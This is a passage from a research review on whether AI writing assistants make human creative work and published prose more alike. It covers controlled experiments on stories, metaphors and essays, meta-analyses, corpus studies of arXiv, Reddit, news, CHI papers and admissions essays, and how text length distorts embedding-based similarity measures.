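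The best-known experiment is Doshi and Hauser's, with 293 writers. About a third had to come up with their own story idea, while the others could get either one idea or up to five from GPT-4. According to The Public's Radio's *Research shows AI can boost creativity for some but at a cost*, 600 evaluators rated the stories for novelty and for "usefulness", which roughly meant whether a story was good enough to publish. Stories by writers who could get up to five ideas were rated 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than unassisted stories. The less creative writers benefited most.

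Doshi and Hauser expressed the rise in similarity as a share of the range of scores among unassisted stories. It was 10.7% of that range with one AI idea and 8.9% with up to five. If the least typical unassisted story had scored 0.60 and the most typical 0.90, one AI idea would have raised the average by about 0.03, which a reader would not notice in any single story. A choice of five ideas restored little or none of the lost variety, perhaps because all five came from the same model. Other researchers have since re-analysed these stories, but Doshi, Hauser and colleagues report the same pattern in later work. *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, their article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes four studies, including one on humorous captions and one on collaborative storytelling, in which AI improved individual work but made the work as a whole less varied.

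In one task from a study by Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. According to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, 94% of the ideas from people using ChatGPT shared overlapping concepts. Axios' *Study* (2025) adds that the models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and that people who combined their own ideas with web searches produced the most unique concepts. The web-search result suggests that outside help doesn't have to narrow the range of ideas. People searching the web can follow different links, while those who ask ChatGPT the same question will often get much the same toy. However, a brick and a fan give a model little to work with, and most requests for help include more about the user's own circumstances.

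### Who supplies the idea

Dong and Yakura ran their metaphor experiment in March 2026, after registering the main plan. They recruited 318 native speakers of English and 326 people with 34 other first languages. Each person wrote metaphors for a boring class, a disgusting food or drink, a terrible film or show, and a messy room. The AI, GPT-4o, offered either five metaphors with explanations or five explanations for a person's own metaphor. People could use, change or ignore its suggestions.

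The scores below are average cosine similarities within each pool, so a higher score means less variety.

| Help from GPT-4o | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| Metaphors and explanations | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| Explanations only | 0.426 | 0.409 |

Receiving metaphors raised the score by 0.036 for native speakers and 0.053 for non-native speakers. Both groups may have lost about the same amount of variety. The non-native speakers' lead in variety almost disappeared, but when Dong and Yakura tested this change, it was well within what chance could produce (p = 0.28).

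The ratings help explain why people would accept the AI's ideas anyway. A separate group of 351 people judged the metaphors without knowing which had involved AI. AI ideas made metaphors more fitting and better explained for both groups, but more novel and surprising only for native speakers. Weak metaphors gained most. On a 100-point scale, the novelty and surprise score of native speakers' metaphors rose by 7.5 points near the bottom of the range and by 4.5 near the top. For non-native speakers, it rose only near the bottom. A person who is stuck therefore has a good reason to take the suggestion, and the cost falls on the pool. (The experiment is recent but the assistant was not, since the version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024.)

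Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, turned the usual arrangement round and put one person into a process otherwise run by AI. Each story passed along a chain in which one contributor planned it, the next wrote it, and others twice reviewed and revised it. Stories from all-AI chains got higher creativity ratings than stories from all-human chains but were less varied. The effect of adding people to the AI chains depended on their role:

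- **Planning** made the stories more varied and kept the creativity ratings at the AI level.
- **Revising** also made the stories more varied, but lowered the ratings.
- **Writing or reviewing** added much less variety.

The reason seems to be that people more often cut or transformed parts of the story, whereas the AI agents tended to keep what was there and elaborate on it. A human plan therefore survived the later AI stages. An AI plan also survived to a large extent when a person wrote the story from it, which is close to what Doshi and Hauser's assisted writers did. The experiment had 333 participants and 427 stories, but these totals include every draft and revision, and each condition had only 21 to 24 complete chains. Still, its result agrees with Dong and Yakura's on a quite different task, and together they are fairly good evidence that the source of the idea matters more than the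 amount of AI text.

### Writers from different cultures

If an assistant draws everyone towards one style, people who already write in a similar style lose less of their own. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) tested this in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They gave 118 people from India and the United States writing tasks connected with their own cultures, with or without AI suggestions. The suggestions drew the Indian participants towards Western ways of writing, in both what they described and how they described it. The Americans also saved more time than the Indians did.

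This is a loss of variety between groups. An Indian writer who starts to explain a festival as if to a foreigner may write more like an American while still differing from other Indians. The experiment supports Sourati and colleagues' concern that convergence has a direction, but it covered only two countries and one kind of assistant, so it can't show how general the effect is.

Letting people work in their first language may be a partial remedy. Dong and Yakura let non-native English speakers using GPT-4o choose which language to work in, and the model then translated their answers into English. Of 228 people, 84 chose their first language, and their metaphors were slightly more varied than those of non-native speakers who worked in English (0.421 against 0.427, where lower means more varied, with native speakers at 0.442). The differences are tiny, and people who prefer to work in Polish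 or Arabic may differ in other ways from those who choose English. A trial that assigned the language at random would be cheap to run and would show whether the language itself matters.

### Essays revised by a model

Students often write an essay and then ask a model to improve it. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) simulated this without student participants. They had GPT-5-mini rewrite 1,375 existing student essays, on car-free cities or the US Electoral College, under each of three instructions. They also had it write 1,375 essays from scratch. GPT-5 then scored every essay for quality and five structural features.

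The average quality score rose under all three instructions, from 2.7 out of 6 to between 4.2 and 4.7. The variance of the structural scores changed as follows.

| Feature | "Please improve" | Strengthen the argument | "Rewrite in your own way" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical connections | −78% | −68% | −69% |
| Originality of structure | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
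| Range of viewpoints | +30% | +4% | +46% |
| Movement between abstract and concrete | +36% | +41% | +31% |

The fall in variation in the first row is very large. Before revision, the least coherent third of the essays averaged 2.1 out of 5 for logical connections and the most coherent third averaged 3.5. After a simple request for improvement, both averaged about 4.1. This is hardly a cultural loss, since few readers would value poorly connected paragraphs. The fall in variation in structural originality is more worrying. Revision moved the essays with the most original structures closer to a standard template and made the most conventional ones slightly less conventional.

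Inoshita and colleagues conclude from the third row that homogenization depends on how people use AI. The instruction to strengthen the argument, which also asked for counterarguments, made the depth of argument more varied. But some of the increases in the table may result from the scoring scale. The original essays averaged only 1.6 out of 5 for range of viewpoints, and scores that close to the minimum can't differ much. Raising them all would let them differ more, whether or not the essays had become more individual.

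GPT-5 also judged the work of a closely related model. If it gives almost any polished essay a 4 for coherence, the variance will collapse even where a teacher would still see differences. And the scores describe structure alone, so an essay for the Electoral College and an essay against it can have identical profiles. (Whether essays also change sides is a separate matter, on which *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* has evidence of a drift towards neutrality.)

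The most important limitation is that no students took part in the revisions. A real student might reject half the changes or put back a favourite example, so the experiment shows only how much the tool alters essays when every change is accepted. With the simplest instruction, the average revised essay's structural scores were more than twice as far from those of the average student essay as from those of the average essay GPT-5-mini wrote by itself. This is a reasonable estimate of the effect for students who paste in an essay and hand in whatever comes back, but it is probably too high for everyone else.

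### The size of the effect

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies of people creating things with AI, using a statistical model that accounts for similarities between results from the same study. The studies appeared between 2022 and early 2026 and covered writing, visual art, idea generation and open-ended tests of creativity (Dolan, 2026, *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*). The conference version of the review, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of d = 0.334 and finds that publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, does not explain it.

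The statistic d measures a difference in units of the ordinary variation between works:

d = (average similarity with AI − average similarity without AI) ÷ standard deviation.

The average assisted work is about a third of a standard deviation closer to the others in its pool. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) earlier found a much larger effect, a g of about −0.86. This g is nearly the same statistic as d, with a small correction for sample size. It is negative because it measures diversity instead of similarity.

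If the similarity scores with and without AI follow bell curves of the same width, the two estimates can be put into plainer terms.

| | No effect | Effect of 0.334 | Effect of 0.86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a random assisted work is more typical than a random unassisted one | 50% | 59% | 73% |
| Assisted works as typical as the most typical 5% of unassisted works | 5% | 9.5% | 22% |
| Assisted works as distinctive as the most distinctive 5% of unassisted works | 5% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

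An effect of 0.334 is minor for an individual writer, as the first row shows. The last row is more concerning because even the smaller effect would halve the number of highly distinctive works, which a publisher or research funder may be looking for. The calculation is only a guide, though, since real scores may not follow the bell curves it assumes, especially in the tails, and the 61 results come from several different measures.

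The two estimates may differ so much partly because Holzner and colleagues had only six observations on diversity, from four studies. A single extreme study could move their average a long way. The choice of tasks may also matter. De Rooij and Biskjaer found the strongest effect when people generated ideas for a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker effects in open-ended tests, such as listing uses for a paperclip. Dolan suggests that people rely more on the model's predictable suggestions when they need a specific solution. If the four earlier studies mostly used defined problems, their average would be higher.

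The effect size, d, also depends on the standard deviation, so it can differ between studies that find the same rise in similarity. For example, if AI raises the average similarity from 0.36 to 0.40 and the scores of individual texts have a standard deviation of 0.12, d is 0.04 ÷ 0.12, or about 0.33. Another research team might average the scores of four texts by each person before making the comparison. If a person's four scores are independent, the standard deviation of their average is half as large, 0.06, and the same 0.04 increase gives a d of about 0.67.

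The estimate of 0.334 is better because it rests on far more evidence. But it averages very different situations, so it would be a mistake to apply it directly to, say, office emails. Most of the studies concern text, and there is too little evidence on music to draw any conclusion. People's ideas can also become more varied when they see AI ideas among other people's, as in the chains that Ashkinaze and colleagues studied.

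### After people stop using the assistant

If the similarity comes only from words and ideas that the model supplies, it should disappear when people work alone again. *Bland new world* (2026), a *Nature* news feature, reported that the similarity remained two months after people used ChatGPT for five days. This was probably the experiment in *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), in which people also used ChatGPT for five days. That early account includes a test after one month but not after two.

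Liu and colleagues recruited 61 university students in China and had each complete two tasks a day for a week. The students had three minutes to list creative uses for an everyday object, and they also had to solve a practical problem, such as finding new functions for virtual-reality glasses. Everyone worked alone on the first and last days. On the five days between, 31 students used ChatGPT (GPT-4) and the other 30 still worked alone. A month later, the students listed uses for a sponge without ChatGPT.

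The table gives the average cosine similarity among the answers in each group.

| | Uses, no ChatGPT | Uses, ChatGPT group | Problems, no ChatGPT | Problems, ChatGPT group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, all working alone | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Days 2–6, average | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Day 7, all working alone | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| One month later | 0.33 | 0.39 | not tested | not tested |

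Most of the gap closed as soon as the students lost access to ChatGPT. A small gap remained on day 7, and for everyday objects it was twice as large a month later. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that people went on producing "AI-like responses" without it. That is possible, because someone who has watched ChatGPT sort the uses of a brick into construction, decoration and exercise may later sort the uses of a sponge in the same way.

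There are several reasons for doubt. A habit picked up in five days should fade, so it is odd that the gap grew. The last test used only one object, and the similarity of answers depends a good deal on the object. Even in the group that never used ChatGPT, similarity ranged from 0.30 to 0.48 from day to day. By a second measure, the spread of the answers on a map of their meanings, former ChatGPT users' answers had not narrowed on day 7, though they had a month later.

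The reported statistical significance (p ≤ 0.001) may also be overstated. Thirty-one people make 465 pairs, but the pairs are not independent. If one student gives very ordinary answers, similarity rises in all 30 pairs that include that student. A test that treats the pairs as independent is too likely to show a significant difference.

De Rooij and Biskjaer combined several studies and also found signs that similarity carries over into later tasks. They rightly call this evidence preliminary, since with so few studies, one experiment on 61 students could strongly influence the result. Padmakumar and He's essays are evidence against this carryover, because people's own sentences stayed varied even while they were writing with the model. A lasting effect on how people think is therefore possible but unproven.

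Persistent similarity is also different from a loss of ability. Kumar and colleagues (2024) found that people who had worked with a language model might do worse on later creative tasks without it, but this finding concerns the quality of their ideas, not their similarity. Liu and colleagues found no such harm. On day 7, former ChatGPT users did about as well as the other students on nearly every rating, and any significant difference was in their favour.

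Nature's feature also reported growing similarity among more than 400,000 journal articles. *AI makes you more creative. Until you stop* (Ghauri, 2026), a short post by a business consultant, seems to describe the same research. Ghauri writes that researchers analysed 419,000 academic papers from before and after ChatGPT's launch, and that authors who used AI published more papers, in higher-ranked journals. He also writes that when the researchers removed the AI, creativity fell below its starting level, leaving a "creativity scar". That claim presumably comes from an experiment, because researchers can't remove AI from papers that are already published. Liu and colleagues' 2024 results do not show such a fall.

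The collection is so large that the growing similarity is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size doesn't identify the cause. Authors chose for themselves whether to use ChatGPT, and those who did may already have been writing more conventional papers or working in crowded fields. Research topics also changed after 2022, when scholars in medicine, education and law began to write about ChatGPT. Their papers would have become more alike even if none of them had used it. The articles are consistent with the experiments but add little evidence that assistants caused the change.

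### A trial that could settle it

The experiments don't show what happens when people use an assistant for months on work they have chosen. Jo and Raghavan point out that much of the evidence comes from set-ups that allow little back-and-forth with the AI, whereas everyday use is open-ended. Nearly all of the experiments also gave every participant the same subject. Outside the laboratory, one person may be writing to a landlord and another writing a eulogy, and their texts will differ whatever the assistant suggests. But an assistant may also influence which subjects people choose, and an experiment that sets the subject can't detect that.

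Newer models could also change the size of the effect. Few of these experiments tested anything later than GPT-4o, and newer assistants may know more about each user. But there is no strong reason to expect newer models to remove the effect, because Patel and colleagues found that different companies' models had, if anything, become more alike by mid-2026.

A convincing trial would therefore last about a year, use current models and collect whatever people chose to write. It would need many separate groups, because diversity is measured across a group's texts taken together. If researchers gave an assistant to one group of 1,000 people and compared it with another 1,000 without one, they would have only two diversity scores, however many texts they collected. With 40 schools or companies of 50 people each, they could assign the assistant to 20 at random and compare their 20 scores with those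 of the other 20. They could then remove the assistant from some groups and test everyone again after two, six and twelve months.

Finding a group that doesn't use AI would be hard. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, more than a billion people use language models, most often for help with writing. Even in Dong and Yakura's 20-minute task, software ended 65 sessions because people kept switching to another tab or window, where they might have been using a language model. Comparing kinds of assistant would be more practical. Some groups could have an assistant that offers ideas immediately, and others one that waits until the user has written a plan. If the assisted texts in the second kind of group stayed varied for a year, and users didn't abandon the tool out of impatience, designers could keep most of the benefit with little loss of variety. If the groups converged equally,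 the timing of help would matter much less than the short experiments suggest.

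## Has published writing become more alike since ChatGPT?

Published writing has changed since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but whether it has become more alike depends on the kind of text and the measure. The broadest case that it has is a study of linguistic diversity by Sourati and colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. They analysed more than 880,000 texts and linked the spread of language models to less variety in style. Other researchers have found wider vocabularies, converging ideas or no clear trend. Some of the reported convergence in online writing only reflects changes in the length of people's texts.

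### Stories, local news and abstracts

Most of the 880,000 texts came from three websites. Sourati and colleagues collected stories from a creative-writing forum on Reddit, articles from Patch, a network of American local news sites, and abstracts of computer science papers from arXiv, where researchers post work before journals publish it. They scored each text on five features, including the share of its words that are distinct and the average distance between grammatically linked words. For every month from January 2018, they calculated the variance of each score across texts and averaged the five variances. They then fitted the equation

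variance = level + a × time + b × launch + c × time since launch,

where "launch" is 0 before ChatGPT's release and 1 afterwards. The number a is the earlier trend, b is any immediate jump, and c is the change in the trend after the release. If people adopted assistants gradually and their styles converged as a result, c should be negative.

Sourati and colleagues also estimated how many of each month's texts AI had written, using a detector called Binoculars that flags text that is unusually predictable to language models. They then tested whether AI use in past months helped forecast the variance. A positive result suggests a connection but doesn't establish that AI use changed the variance.

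| | Trend before the release | Immediate shift | Change in trend afterwards | Past AI use helped to forecast variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv abstracts | Falling | None detected | Downward | Yes |
| Patch articles | Rising slightly | Sharp fall | Downward (p = 0.049) | No |
| Reddit stories | No clear trend | None detected | Downward | Yes |

The change in the diversity trend after ChatGPT's release was downward on all three sites, which is the best evidence in this part of the study. But arXiv abstracts had already been growing more alike for almost five years before the release. Afterward they did so nearly three times as fast, so assistants may have sped up a convergence that something else had started.

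Only Patch shows an immediate shift, and the fall seems too sudden for a tool that reporters were only starting to try. A change in how Patch edited or stored its articles might explain it. Past AI use did not help forecast the variance at Patch. Sourati and colleagues suggest that editors' standards limited the effect of AI, although they had chosen Patch partly because it regulates its writers less than larger outlets do. The forecasting test is not strong evidence against an effect either, because the Patch data stop a year after ChatGPT's release.

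For Reddit, the forecasting test used the previous 20 months of both series, which meant estimating 41 numbers from about 62 months of data. A model that flexible can fit chance patterns. Several of the five features also depend on text length. Longer texts repeat more words, for example, so a smaller share of their words are distinct. If stories became more uniform in length, their scores would vary less even if people wrote as differently as before. Sourati and colleagues describe no adjustment for length.

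### Polishing older texts

Sourati and colleagues used GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro to polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts. The developers have since replaced all three models. The table shows how the variance of an overall complexity score changed under two of the twelve instructions.

| Model and instruction | Abstracts | Reddit stories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro, rephrase | −21% | −16% |
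| Gemini Pro, improve syntax and grammar | −18% | −24% |
| GPT-3.5, rephrase | −22% | −31% |
| GPT-3.5, improve syntax and grammar | −21% | −25% |
| Llama 3, rephrase | −29% | −50% |
| Llama 3, improve syntax and grammar | +23% | −24% |

Variety usually fell moderately, and ten of the twelve changes are statistically significant reductions. The 16% fall could be chance. The abstracts became more varied when Llama 3 corrected their grammar, but that rise is reliable on only one of the researchers' two tests.

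These figures do not translate directly into a forecast for a website, where some people polish their texts and others don't. Suppose that unpolished texts have a variance of 100, and that polishing lowers the variance to 75 but raises the average score by 10. If a share s of writers polish, the total variance is

100(1 − s) + 75s + 100s(1 − s).

The last term comes from the gap between polished and unpolished texts. When 20% of writers polish, the total rises to 111, and it falls below 100 only when more than 75% do. These numbers are invented, but Sourati and colleagues found that average scores rose after ChatGPT's release. A website could therefore look more varied in the early years of adoption even though the polished texts resemble one another.

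Polishing also weakened clues about who had written a text. Sourati and colleagues trained programs to predict authors' traits from original texts, then applied them to rewritten ones. For the age group of members of Congress, the programs' score on a scale from 0 to 1 fell from 0.351 to 0.260, barely above the 0.244 expected from guessing. The programs often misclassified rewritten speeches by Republicans as speeches by Democrats, and rewriting generally raised authors' predicted ages. If people polished their texts this way in real life, differences between groups would shrink. But the programs were trained only on unpolished texts, so some of their errors may be due to the unfamiliar style. A program trained on polished texts might recover part of the lost information.

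### News in 34 languages

Many researchers look for AI's influence by counting words such as "delve". *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) identifies such words without starting from a list. For each language, Juzek took up to 100,000 news sentences from 2020 and 2021, gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini the first half of each to complete, and compared the results with the real second halves. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's completions and in 16 of the journalists' originals.

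Juzek then tracked the 20 words that the model overused most in each language. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, these words became more common in the news in 26 languages and less common in eight, with an average rise of 15.1%. Their use rose 25.5% in English and 70.8% in German but fell 29.9% in Japanese. Words that the model and the journalists had used about equally often became 4.5% less common. Juzek could not correct for yearly changes in the mix of news sites in the collection, so the average is more reliable than the figure for any one language.

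In 24 of the 34 languages, the model overused verbs that mean "emphasize", "stress" or "highlight", so the same preferences may be influencing many languages at once. Juzek cautions that this does not show that languages are becoming more similar overall. It also doesn't show that journalists within a country are writing more alike, because they could use these verbs more on average and still differ from one another as much as before.

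Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich (2025), in *Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization*, tested whether vocabulary had become less varied between roughly 30,000 English-language articles from 2018 and a similar number from 2024. Words typical of AI rose from 0.23% to 0.35% of the text. One of three measures of vocabulary showed more variety in 2024, and the other two changed about as little as they did between random halves of the same year's articles. The researchers therefore found no homogenization, but they doubt that their measures could have detected it. Their doubt is justified, because each measure scores the variety of words within a single article and does not measure how similar articles are to each other.

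### Scientific papers

Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, studied the full text of 14,262 papers from all 44 volumes of CHI, the main conference on how people use computers, from 1982 to 2026. Words were longer in 2024–2026 than in 2021–2023, and vocabulary was 18.9% more varied on one measure, while sentence lengths stayed as irregular as before. A program could tell fairly well whether a paper came from before or after 2024 using only the frequencies of common words such as "across" and "of", so the style had changed as well as the subject matter.

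Kosch and colleagues conclude that CHI prose did not homogenize. But vocabulary and sentence rhythm are again features of single papers. The more relevant test compared papers with one another. For each year, the researchers drew samples of 25 papers, kept the first 2,000 words of each, and calculated the share of four-word phrases that appeared in at least two papers.

| Years | Share of four-word phrases in two or more papers |
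|---|---|
| 2009–2020 | 0.37–0.41% |
| 2021–2025 | 0.42–0.45% |
| 2026 | 0.39% |

The CHI papers shared more phrases for five years, but the rise began in 2021, three years before the first conference whose authors could have used ChatGPT widely. Phrase sharing returned to its old range in 2026, when authors were presumably using AI assistants most. They may have learned to avoid obvious AI phrasing. "Delve" became about nine times as common between 2022 and 2024 and was back at its old level by 2026, though "underscore" kept rising. CHI also replaced its page limit with a word limit in 2021 and more than doubled in size between 2022 and 2026, which may have affected how many phrases papers shared.

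This measure is also easy to get wrong. In an earlier version of the analysis, the most widely shared phrases of 2020 came from the publisher's copyright notice. The notice appeared in 80% of the 25 papers sampled that year but in only 6% of papers the year before, so it created trends unrelated to the authors' own writing.

In *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, Hubarava and Ineichen (2026) looked for changes in writing trends after November 2022 in nearly 639,000 abstracts from medicine, biology, statistics and AI. Word length began to increase faster in all four fields. Sentences became grammatically shallower relative to earlier trends, and their depth varied less within each abstract. This reduced variation, too, is uniformity within a text, not between texts. Hubarava and Ineichen do not attribute the changes to language models.

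There is better evidence that scientists with different native languages have come to write more alike in English, but most of this change predates ChatGPT. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) reports that programs became worse at identifying scientific authors' native languages from their English. Scores fell by 10 to 12 percentage points between the period before neural networks and the period after language models arrived. Most of the fall coincided with better machine translation around 2016. The later fall was smaller and could have been chance, although having a language model rewrite the papers removed more of the clues to native language. Language models seem to be continuing a change in these scientists' writing that began with machine translation.

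### Admissions essays

*The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, by Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, is the largest study of ideas in real writing. It compared personal essays by 372,793 applicants to four American universities, written before and after ChatGPT's release. After the release, individual essays used more varied words, but the sentences within an essay expressed more similar ideas, and different applicants' essays became more alike in theme. These shifts were largest among applicants from racial and linguistic minorities.

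These essays help explain why the richer vocabulary found in the news and CHI studies doesn't rule out convergence. An applicant can replace three uses of "important" with "vital", "crucial" and "pivotal" and still tell the same story about a sports injury as everyone else. Readers may even reward the varied wording. Raters judged the later essays more creative, which Moon and colleagues attribute to their more varied vocabulary. According to an opinion article in To Vima, an AI evaluator trained on experts' ratings acquired the same preference.

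The before-and-after comparison can't prove that ChatGPT was responsible. For example, the US Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions in June 2023, which gave minority applicants a new reason to change what they wrote about. *Impersonal Statements*, an earlier version of the study with over 160,000 essays, reports checks that ruled out earlier trends and the pandemic as explanations. Moon and colleagues also ran three controlled experiments, which strengthen the case because AI use produced the same combination of more varied words and more similar ideas.

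Other research on admissions essays suggests that convergence may not help the applicants who rely on AI most. *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (2026) finds that applicants with greater estimated use of language models were less likely to be admitted, and that the size of the penalty differed between socioeconomic groups. Poorer applicants may turn to a model because they can't afford a tutor, then submit an essay that resembles many others.

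### Why longer texts look more alike

The admissions study and many others measure similarity with embeddings, the lists of numbers that models compute from texts. Liu and Shu showed in November 2026 that some of these measures respond to length before meaning. They started with Liu's earlier study of two Reddit forums, one where people ask conservatives questions and one where they ask liberals. There, conservatives' comments seemed to become more alike after December 2022, relative to their earlier trend, while liberals' comments changed much less.

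The embeddings came from DeBERTa, a model that nobody had trained to judge whether texts are similar. DeBERTa gives each word its own list of numbers, and the study averaged these lists to get one for the whole comment. All the lists have a large part in common, whatever the comment is about. In a simplified model where words differ from this common part independently, the expected similarity of two unrelated texts of k words is roughly

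cosine ≈ C ÷ (C + S/k),

where C is the squared length of the common part and S is the average squared length of one word's deviation from it. A longer text averages over more words, so the deviations cancel and the common part dominates. If C and S are equal, the cosine is 0.91 for texts of ten words and 0.99 for texts of 150.

Real words are not independent, so Liu and Shu tested the effect by cutting the same 20,000 comments to different lengths. With DeBERTa, the average cosine rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150. This increase was eight times the break that Liu had reported, even though the comments, authors and topics were the same. Training a model to judge similarity does not always remove the effect. Among models trained this way, BGE's average rose even more, from 0.452 to 0.612, while mpnet's stayed nearly flat.

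On the conservative forum, a change in comment length could look like a sudden change in similarity. Comments there shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stopped shrinking. Their measured similarity fell along with their length and then levelled off. In an earlier analysis, Liu extended the downward trend in similarity beyond 2022 and treated the gap between that projection and the level trend as a sudden convergence.

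### The equal-length placebo

To measure how much of the result came from length, Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length. The replacement could come from either forum, any month and any author, so the new data kept only the pattern of lengths. They repeated the analysis on 50 such datasets. The difference between conservatives and liberals was originally 0.0089 in their sample. With the random comments it was 0.0072 on average, or 81% of the original difference.

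They then sorted the comments into five length bands, compared comments within each band, and averaged the results. The difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant with any of the three models. With mpnet and all 6.06 million comments, the estimated difference was zero.

In the corrected data, conservatives and liberals posting in the same forum grew more alike between 2019 and 2022, but the trend stopped before ChatGPT's release. Liu and Shu chose the corrected measure after discovering the problem, so they present this as a description of two forums and don't claim to know the cause.

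On Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, length produced a false convergence in the opposite way. Liu and Shu studied 575,000 answers posted on eight of the sites between January 2018 and March 2024. On the two largest technical sites, similarity as measured by DeBERTa jumped after November 2022, but answers had also grown longer, from 95 to 110 words on one of them. Random answers of equal length showed the same jump. After Liu and Shu allowed for length, none of the three models showed answers on the technical sites becoming more alike. This is evidence against a rapid convergence there, though it covers only the first 16 months after ChatGPT's release.

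News events create another false signal. In the liberal forum, similarity rose most in the week of 7 October 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel. Many people were discussing the same subject that week, though possibly in quite different ways. A study that only compares the years before and after ChatGPT would count the rise in similarity in such weeks as convergence.

### A correction that can reverse the result

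A common remedy is to subtract the average of all the embeddings, which removes the part they share, and then rescale each one to length 1. Researchers call these steps centering and renormalizing. Liu and Shu applied them to embeddings of the stories from Doshi and Hauser's experiment.

With the uncorrected embeddings, the assisted stories were still more similar to one another than the unassisted ones in all three models, by 0.29 to 0.50 standard deviations on the type of measure Doshi and Hauser used. Centering and renormalizing the embeddings reversed the result in all three, making the assisted stories appear more varied than the unassisted ones.

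The stretching caused the reversal. Stories written with AI ideas were closer to the overall average, so little remained of them after the subtraction. A story just north of the average and one just south of it are nearly identical, but once both are stretched to full length, they point in opposite directions and look as different as two stories can. When Liu and Shu instead measured each story's squared distance from the centre of its own group, without stretching, the original effect returned.

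The assisted stories were also 10% to 17% longer than the others. With length controlled, the DeBERTa estimate fell to 0.21 standard deviations and was no longer quite significant (p = 0.06). Length can therefore still affect the comparison despite random assignment, because an assistant can lengthen the texts it helps with. But the effect stayed in the same direction, and the experiment's original measure used a suitably trained model.

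### Which studies the criticism reaches

Liu and Shu examined 31 studies that use embeddings to measure homogenization or diversity, and judged 10 of them to be at medium or higher risk of distortion from differences in text length. The risk is greatest when a study compares different periods, because the length of people's texts rarely stays the same for years. The 10 include Moon and colleagues' comparison of admissions essays and Patel and colleagues' finding that newer models give more similar answers. These results could still be right. Personal statements, for instance, usually have a word limit, which restricts how far their average length can drift. Running the equal-length test on the essays would show whether length affected the result. The test would also be useful for any embedding-based trend in the collection of more than 400,000 journal articles that *Nature* reported on.

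The criticism does not apply directly to Sourati and colleagues' variances, Juzek's word counts or the shared phrases in CHI papers, because none of these measures is a cosine between embeddings. They can still depend on text length in other ways, which is why Kosch and colleagues cut every sampled paper to 2,000 words. The criticism is also unlikely to affect most controlled experiments, including Doshi and Hauser's.

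For future studies, Liu and Shu recommend that researchers:

- report how similar random, unrelated texts are, so that readers can judge whether a score is high
- use a model with training in sentence similarity, and more than one if possible
- compare texts within bands of similar length
- publish the equal-length placebo beside the main result
- separate a shared topic from a shared way of writing about it
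- try several starting dates, and run the analysis on artificial data with no effect to see how often it gives a false alarm

The last check matters because false alarms were common. Liu and Shu's own time-series test found a significant break in 10% to 15% of runs on artificial data in which nothing had changed, rather than the expected 5%. Sourati and colleagues used a somewhat different method, but the change in trend they found for Patch (p = 0.049) deserves the same caution.

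### Evidence that would settle the question

In all these studies of published text, any other change in late 2022 or 2023 can look like an effect of ChatGPT, which became available to almost everyone at once. Researchers also have to guess who used it. A better study would follow the same authors for several years before and after they began using an assistant, with their consent and with records from their writing software. Because people start at different times, the assistant's effect would be easier to separate from other changes that happened on a particular date.

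The researchers would compare texts of similar length and subject, and measure wording and ideas separately. If assistants cause convergence, each group's texts should become more alike soon after its members adopt one, and more so among heavy users. If writers who have not yet adopted one converge at the same pace, something else must be the cause, perhaps older tools such as machine translation or imitation of other people's AI-assisted prose. To tell those two apart, the records would need to begin before 2016, when neural translation arrived, because imitation of AI prose could only have started after 2022.

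## Do opinions and arguments narrow as well as style?

Language models make fewer distinct arguments than people do, and assistants can change what their users write and think. It doesn't follow that a whole population's views are converging, and there is no good evidence yet that they are.

Views can move without becoming more alike. If two people rate a policy 2 and 4 on a five-point scale and an assistant moves each of them up by half a point, they end at 2.5 and 4.5 and disagree as much as before. If it instead moves each a quarter of the way towards 5, they end at 2.75 and 4.25 and disagree less. The average rises from 3 to 3.5 in both cases, so a study that reports only the average can't show whether the views became more alike.

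### The range of arguments

The best evidence on arguments comes from Kim and colleagues' study of New York Times debates. In samples of up to five essays on the same question, 65.3% of the humans' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'.

A simple case helps to interpret these percentages. If five writers choose independently among k equally likely arguments, the chance that no one else picks a given writer's argument is ((k − 1) ÷ k)⁴, which is 6% with two arguments, 41% with five and 66% with ten. The human contributors were therefore about as varied as people choosing among ten arguments, while the models were less varied than people choosing between two.

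In the debate about cleanliness, all five models at first gave the same answer. When Kim and colleagues asked for varied essays, four of the five also called for better education about handwashing, as one human had. Only one model produced anything like the human essay on religious purification. The models also made points that no human had made, for example that Americans are careful at home but dangerously careless in public. Across all the debates, a typical model still missed about half of the human arguments, but 40% to 52% of each model's arguments had no human counterpart.

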